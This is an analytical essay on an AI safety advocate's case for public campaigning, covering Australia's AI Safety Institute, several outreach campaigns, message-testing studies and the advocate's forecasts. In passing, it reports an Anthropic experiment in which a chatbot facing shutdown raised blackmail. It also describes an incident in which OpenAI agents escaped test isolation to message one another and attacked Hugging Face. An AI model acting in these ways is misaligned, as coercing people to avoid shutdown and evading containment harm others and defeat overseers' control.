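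Another commenter replied that the bias works in both directions, and that action-minded people probably overrate protest and underrate research. This seems right, and it applies to Kyriacos, a marketer who had concluded that the field needed marketing. Temperament may explain people's views, but it can't show which view is correct. Funding was another, more ordinary explanation, since Kyriacos's own grant did not cover lobbying. They had planned to report again after 50 emails, but their total stopped at 21.

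After meeting more than 100 people in AI safety over six months, Kyriacos complained elsewhere that a surprising number had arrived late or unprepared, or not at all, and worried about how the movement would deal with government. One person replied that they put less effort into meetings that others had requested without a clear purpose. Still, if Kyriacos was right, volunteers would need some training before meeting a minister.

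### Australia's institute

When the Australian government began setting up an AI advisory body inside its industry department, Kyriacos took it as a sign that an institute was coming. Kyriacos put the chance of Australia having one at 30% within nine months, 50% within 12 and 80% within 18. The government then took down the page about the body, and Kyriacos guessed that it had announced the plan too early.

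The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). ABC News (2026) reported in May that its first general manager would be Dr Conroy, who had worked on AI ethics for the military and the Queensland government. It is unclear exactly when Kyriacos made the forecast, so the table shows the earliest date they could have made it for an institute to arrive within each period.

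| What counts as having an institute | Within 9 months (30%) | Within 12 months (50%) | Within 18 months (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The announcement, November 2025 | Late February 2025 or later | Late November 2024 or later | Late May 2024 or later |
| The first general manager, May 2026 | August 2025 or later | May 2025 or later | November 2024 or later |

If Kyriacos was writing in the second half of 2024, the announcement came within 18 months, but the general manager may not have arrived in that time. Either result is compatible with a sensible forecast, because an event with an 80% chance of happening should fail to happen one time in five.

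Kyriacos also put a 75% chance on local campaigners having brought the institute forward, perhaps by six months, though he said he had "no clue" about the length. The estimate is still hard to check. Many others were asking for an institute. In August 2024, Australians for AI Safety (2024) publicised a submission to a parliamentary inquiry in which more than 40 experts did so. Ed Husic, then industry minister, had promised one alongside other governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A year later, according to *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (Australians for AI Safety, 2025), Australia was the only signatory that had not delivered. Campaigners may have prevented an even longer delay, but there is no good reason to credit Kyriacos's emails with the outcome.

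Ayres and Charlton, the responsible ministers, announced in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that the institute would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. The government's National AI Plan followed on 2 December 2025, according to an email that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released. In May 2026, while the institute was still "being established", Australia signed an agreement with Britain to share expertise on testing AI systems, according to the department's *Australia and UK strengthen partnership safe and secure AI*.

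Australia's AI Safety Institute has modest funding. Kate Chaney's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026) puts it at $30 million over four years, and Britain's equivalent gets 16 times as much. By July the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, was calling the institute "a national testing capability", and Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, was asking whether it would be enough.

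The government's reasons for acting also differ from Kyriacos's. In a July 2026 speech, Charlton said that low public trust was the greatest threat to Australia's success with AI, and that people would use AI more if it did less harm. Public opinion seems to have mattered to the minister, much as Kyriacos had hoped. But Charlton wanted safety to speed up AI adoption, while Kyriacos wanted an institute as a first step towards stopping AI development.

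## How later campaigns and studies bear on the case, 2025 to 2026

Kyriacos stopped at 21 emails, but in 2025 and 2026 several organisations took AI risk to the public with far more money than the Campaign for AI Safety ever had. Nothing suggests that they got the idea from Kyriacos, but their work bears on the case for mass outreach because it gives some idea of what outreach can do. Most of the available figures are viewer counts, and very few measure what viewers thought or did afterwards.

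### Reaching millions

In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute launched its American advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million. Combs describes two of the 60-second advertisements in *'Protect what's human'*. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and says that machines cannot raise children. The other is about the hands that built America. Megan Garcia, whose son took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign.

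Neither advertisement seems to mention extinction, although the institute had recently gathered hundreds of prominent signatories for a petition to prohibit superintelligence. A viewer could agree with everything in the advertisements without learning that the institute wants a prohibition. There seem to be no public figures on how many people saw them or whether they changed anyone's mind.

Eight million dollars is a lot for AI safety, but its opponents have raised much more. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that Leading the Future, a pro-AI political network backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reportedly raised more than $75 million. Kyriacos was right that the AI safety side has less money, which makes cheap ways of reaching people more valuable.

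All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and the first months of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science series, drew 1.8 million with ControlAI's sponsorship. Sponsoring established creators evidently brings more views than building a new channel, but the cost per viewer can't be calculated without knowing what ControlAI paid. The Future of Life Institute has also funded 30 creator projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

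A video view doesn't show that the viewer's opinion changed. Green takes several positions on AI seriously, but told the newspaper "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'". Since Green remained unconvinced even while working with ControlAI, many of SciShow's viewers probably remained unconvinced too.

Chasing views can also distort the message. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, made one that flopped about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. That is a major success at getting attention, which is on Kyriacos's 2023 list, but the view count doesn't show whether viewers came away with an accurate idea of the experiment.

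The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, planned broader public outreach and hired John Sherman around the middle of 2025. Sherman was a journalist whose podcast on AI risk had gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. The center's announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, lists video advertisements, new podcasts and grassroots partnerships among its plans. Sherman promised to tell people that extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

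Sherman held the job for a little over two weeks. The organisation parted ways with Sherman after clips surfaced of a podcast on which Sherman had called burning down the AI companies' labs the "proper reaction" to their race. Sherman expressed regret for the language and explained that the reasonable reaction would be to shut down AI development. The planned campaigns had no time to run their course under Sherman, so the episode is not evidence about whether they would have worked, but it does show how much an organisation risks by relying on a single spokesperson.

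### Wilson's three-minute test

Noah Wilson, who had taken a course with BlueDot, tried to measure opinion directly by surveying 100 Americans, 80 recruited through Prolific and 20 from among friends and family. Each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI, spending about three minutes on average, and then answered two questions about how the text had affected them. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation (Wilson's abstract gives 81%). Far fewer gave the stronger answers, with 21% "much more concerned" and 32% "much more supportive".

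Wilson concluded that influencing people's views of these risks is "highly tractable", but the study can't support that much confidence. All four groups read a warning about AI, so there was no control group that read nothing or read about something else. The study also asked people to report their own change of mind, and anyone who has just read a page of warnings can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, especially friends and family. Wilson describes no follow-up, so the concern may have faded within hours.

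Wilson also reported an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 for concern and misread it as a moderate shift in how concerned people were. Here, *f* measures how much the four groups differed from one another. If all four texts had raised concern equally, *f* would have been zero. The differences between the groups were small enough that they could be due to chance (*p* = 0.179). A story about gradual loss of control scored highest, a result that is worth testing again but not yet established.

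Researchers could improve the study by giving half the participants an unrelated text, asking everyone the same questions about AI without mentioning any change, and repeating the questions a month later. Wilson's Prolific respondents cost about $1.57 each, so two rounds with 1,000 people might cost a little over $3,000. An organisation with $8 million to spend on advertisements could easily afford to do this before choosing a message.

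### Jobs and children, or extinction?

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans now working on AI safety, has come closer to the message testing that Kyriacos asked for in 2023. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Fifteen times, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall and ranked only fourth even among people aged 18 to 24.

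Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with things they can't connect to their own lives. Parents can imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. Search data are consistent with this. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and summits of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" picked up only in late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides involving chatbots.

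The test is useful, but it forces people to choose and doesn't measure whether they would act. A jobs message could be more popular and still produce fewer letters to politicians, like the invented radio sketch about a robot butler. The focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme, because people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

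People can also rank a concern last without being indifferent to it. Trippenbach and colleagues note that in various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. That is about the same as the shares who worried about jobs (57%) and relationships (60%) in Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries. Loss of control is not quite the same as extinction, but it is much closer to it than losing a job is.

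ControlAI takes the opposite approach and campaigns directly on extinction risk. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) says that people who advised the group to focus on "current issues" instead "were wrong". ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 had supported its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. Alfour describes a simple pipeline in which campaigners get people's attention, through advertisements or cold emails, then tell them about the risk. This implies that most people are uninformed about the risk rather than unconvinced by the arguments. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, similarly speaks of a "massive awareness gap".

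This is a fair challenge to Trippenbach and colleagues, who treat three years of prominent warnings without mass mobilisation as evidence that the message fails. If few people heard more than a headline, those years are weak evidence of how people would respond to the full argument. The support of 112 lawmakers is also the most substantial political result of any of these campaigns, and far more than Kyriacos got from four meetings. But supporting a campaign falls short of passing a law, and the politicians who accepted were probably sympathetic already, as with Kyriacos's meetings.

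The two sides also describe different situations. A lawmaker in a briefing can ask questions and hear a long answer, while someone watching television gets 60 seconds. Extinction could therefore be the right subject for a briefing even if it is wrong for an advertisement. Kyriacos had treated channel and message as separate choices, but these results suggest that campaigners should test them together.

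Another reason to lead with extinction is that campaigners tend to get what they ask for. Anton Leicht, a commentator who opposes building a popular movement, told Transformer that such a movement would drop existential risk as it tried to address everyone's concerns. Crowds will turn out for child safety laws or a halt to data centres, but neither would do much to stop a company building superintelligence. The BlueDot dispute raised a similar worry, on a smaller scale, about people who come for one thing and find another.

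Sherman answered that campaigners need to "take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever organises will shape the result. McCoy sees lost jobs and surveillance as symptoms of unaccountable power, which also lets companies take existential risks. This is a plausible link between the two causes. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who join a campaign because of jobs stay because of extinction risk, though a campaign could do so by asking its recruits after six months what they still want from government.

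### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, the man had written about existential risk on Substack and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over the previous couple of years. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and other industry figures blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers".

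The most serious form of the backlash objection is that if campaigners convince enough people that a few executives may be about to kill everyone, one of those people may decide that violence is justified. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". *Transformer* compared AI campaigning with the climate movement, which has spent decades telling the public about existential stakes without causing the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. Political organising may even make violence less likely by giving angry people something else to do.

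The climate comparison is only partly reassuring. Climate campaigners have usually described damage that builds up over decades, while some AI campaigners say that a handful of companies could cause human extinction within a few years. Someone who believes the claim about AI has a stronger motive to act at once.

Still, one case can't show that public campaigning causes violence. The suspect had evidently encountered the arguments, but people may seek out PauseAI because they already fear extinction, or look for a cause because they are already drawn to violence. Almost no one else who has heard the same arguments has attacked anyone. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people over shots at Altman's house, and they reportedly had no connection with the first suspect. Lehane had an obvious interest in blaming the critics of the company under attack, because he works for it. *Transformer*'s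 suggestion that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad movement rests on the same single case.

The Center for AI Safety dropped Sherman over talk of burning down labs, almost a year before anyone attacked Altman's house. Campaigns can reasonably ban such talk even if the chance that it inspires anyone is tiny, because they lose very little by doing so.

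The evidence on polarisation is mixed. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money flowing into opposing camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers either support AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. Industry-funded political committees also use "doomers" as an insult. But the Future of Life Institute could point to a declaration endorsed by both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. For now, the split seems to be more between the industry's allies and its critics than between left and right, though that could change if one party adopts the cause as its own.

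### Kyriacos's forecasts

By late January 2025, Kyriacos had predicted that AI products would keep improving for a couple of years without public concern rising much. They expected capable digital agents to then set off a surge of concern, around 2026, at least as big as the one after ChatGPT's release.

The timing looks good for a public campaign. An earlier overview of polling, GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, found mixed sentiment that perhaps leaned towards concern. By spring 2026, American voters in an NBC News poll gave AI a worse net rating than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In Britain, King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 57% of the public expect AI to cause widespread unemployment. Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, cites a Pew survey in which Americans expected by a wide margin that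 AI would be bad for society, and points out that they had welcomed the internet in 1999. That contrast makes it harder to dismiss hostility to AI as the usual nervousness about anything new.

These surveys asked different questions, so they can't show exactly how much concern grew. They also don't show that agents caused the increase. People's complaints were often about jobs, children and data centres.

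Kyriacos was also "pretty confident" that a majority would soon have "very negative attitudes towards big AI labs". This forecast is harder to judge because most polls are about AI rather than the companies developing it. In Seismic's June 2025 survey, 42% of people said that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% said that they did. The 42% is less than a majority, and the people in it don't necessarily have "very negative" attitudes. Opinion has probably worsened since, so the forecast may have come true.

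Kyriacos's unemployment forecast has held up poorly. He saw a "good chance" of 15% unemployment in less than two years, mainly because of digital agents, and elsewhere suggested a rise from 5% to 15% in three years. A commenter, huw, replied that American unemployment had risen by only 0.7 percentage points in the nearly two years since ChatGPT's release, and asked what would cause a ten-point jump. Larks noted that the rate had gone from 5% to 10% in about two years during the financial crisis. Kyriacos's three-year rise would be about a third faster than that and last longer.

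Project Liberty's *The AI jobs crisis* found no such jump in the United States in early 2026. The two-year forecast expires in January 2027 at the latest, which leaves almost no time for one. The three-year version expires some time in 2027, but it would come true only if employment collapsed, and no such collapse has started.

Kyriacos justified the forecast of public hostility by pointing to mass unemployment, but public opinion worsened while most people kept their jobs. This slightly strengthens the wider case, since campaigners don't have to wait for mass layoffs before the public will listen.

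### TARA and a script for Father's Day

Most of Kyriacos's own recent work has been in technical training. In early 2026, their LessWrong profile described them as founder and director of the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, or TARA, the course that had accepted about 75 people. It runs for 14 weeks, with Saturday classes, and teaches the curriculum of ARENA, an established programme for technical AI safety. Kyriacos designed it for people who can't move city or pause their careers. The first round of 2026 covered Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore.

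The same profile still included a call for a global moratorium on superintelligence until the world had agreed to create it. Kyriacos's move into technical work, which he thought the field overvalued, was therefore not necessarily a retreat from public campaigning. Someone can think outreach deserves a larger share of the field's effort and still spend their own time training engineers.

Kyriacos also kept trying to explain AI risk to people outside the field. On Australian Father's Day, in early September, they shared a script to read aloud to relatives, which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written at their request. It recounts an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation during a test, found a way to message one another. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The script never uses the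 word "extinction", and it mentions AI slipping out of human control only near the end, after the listener has heard about a real event.

This sensibly avoids choosing between nearer harms and extinction, because the incident is recent and easy to picture but still bears directly on loss of control. The messenger is also someone the audience knows, much like the "regular people" Sherman wanted to recruit as surrogates. But the script doesn't end by asking the family to do anything, as it would need to do to meet Kyriacos's 2023 test that a persuasive message gets people to act.
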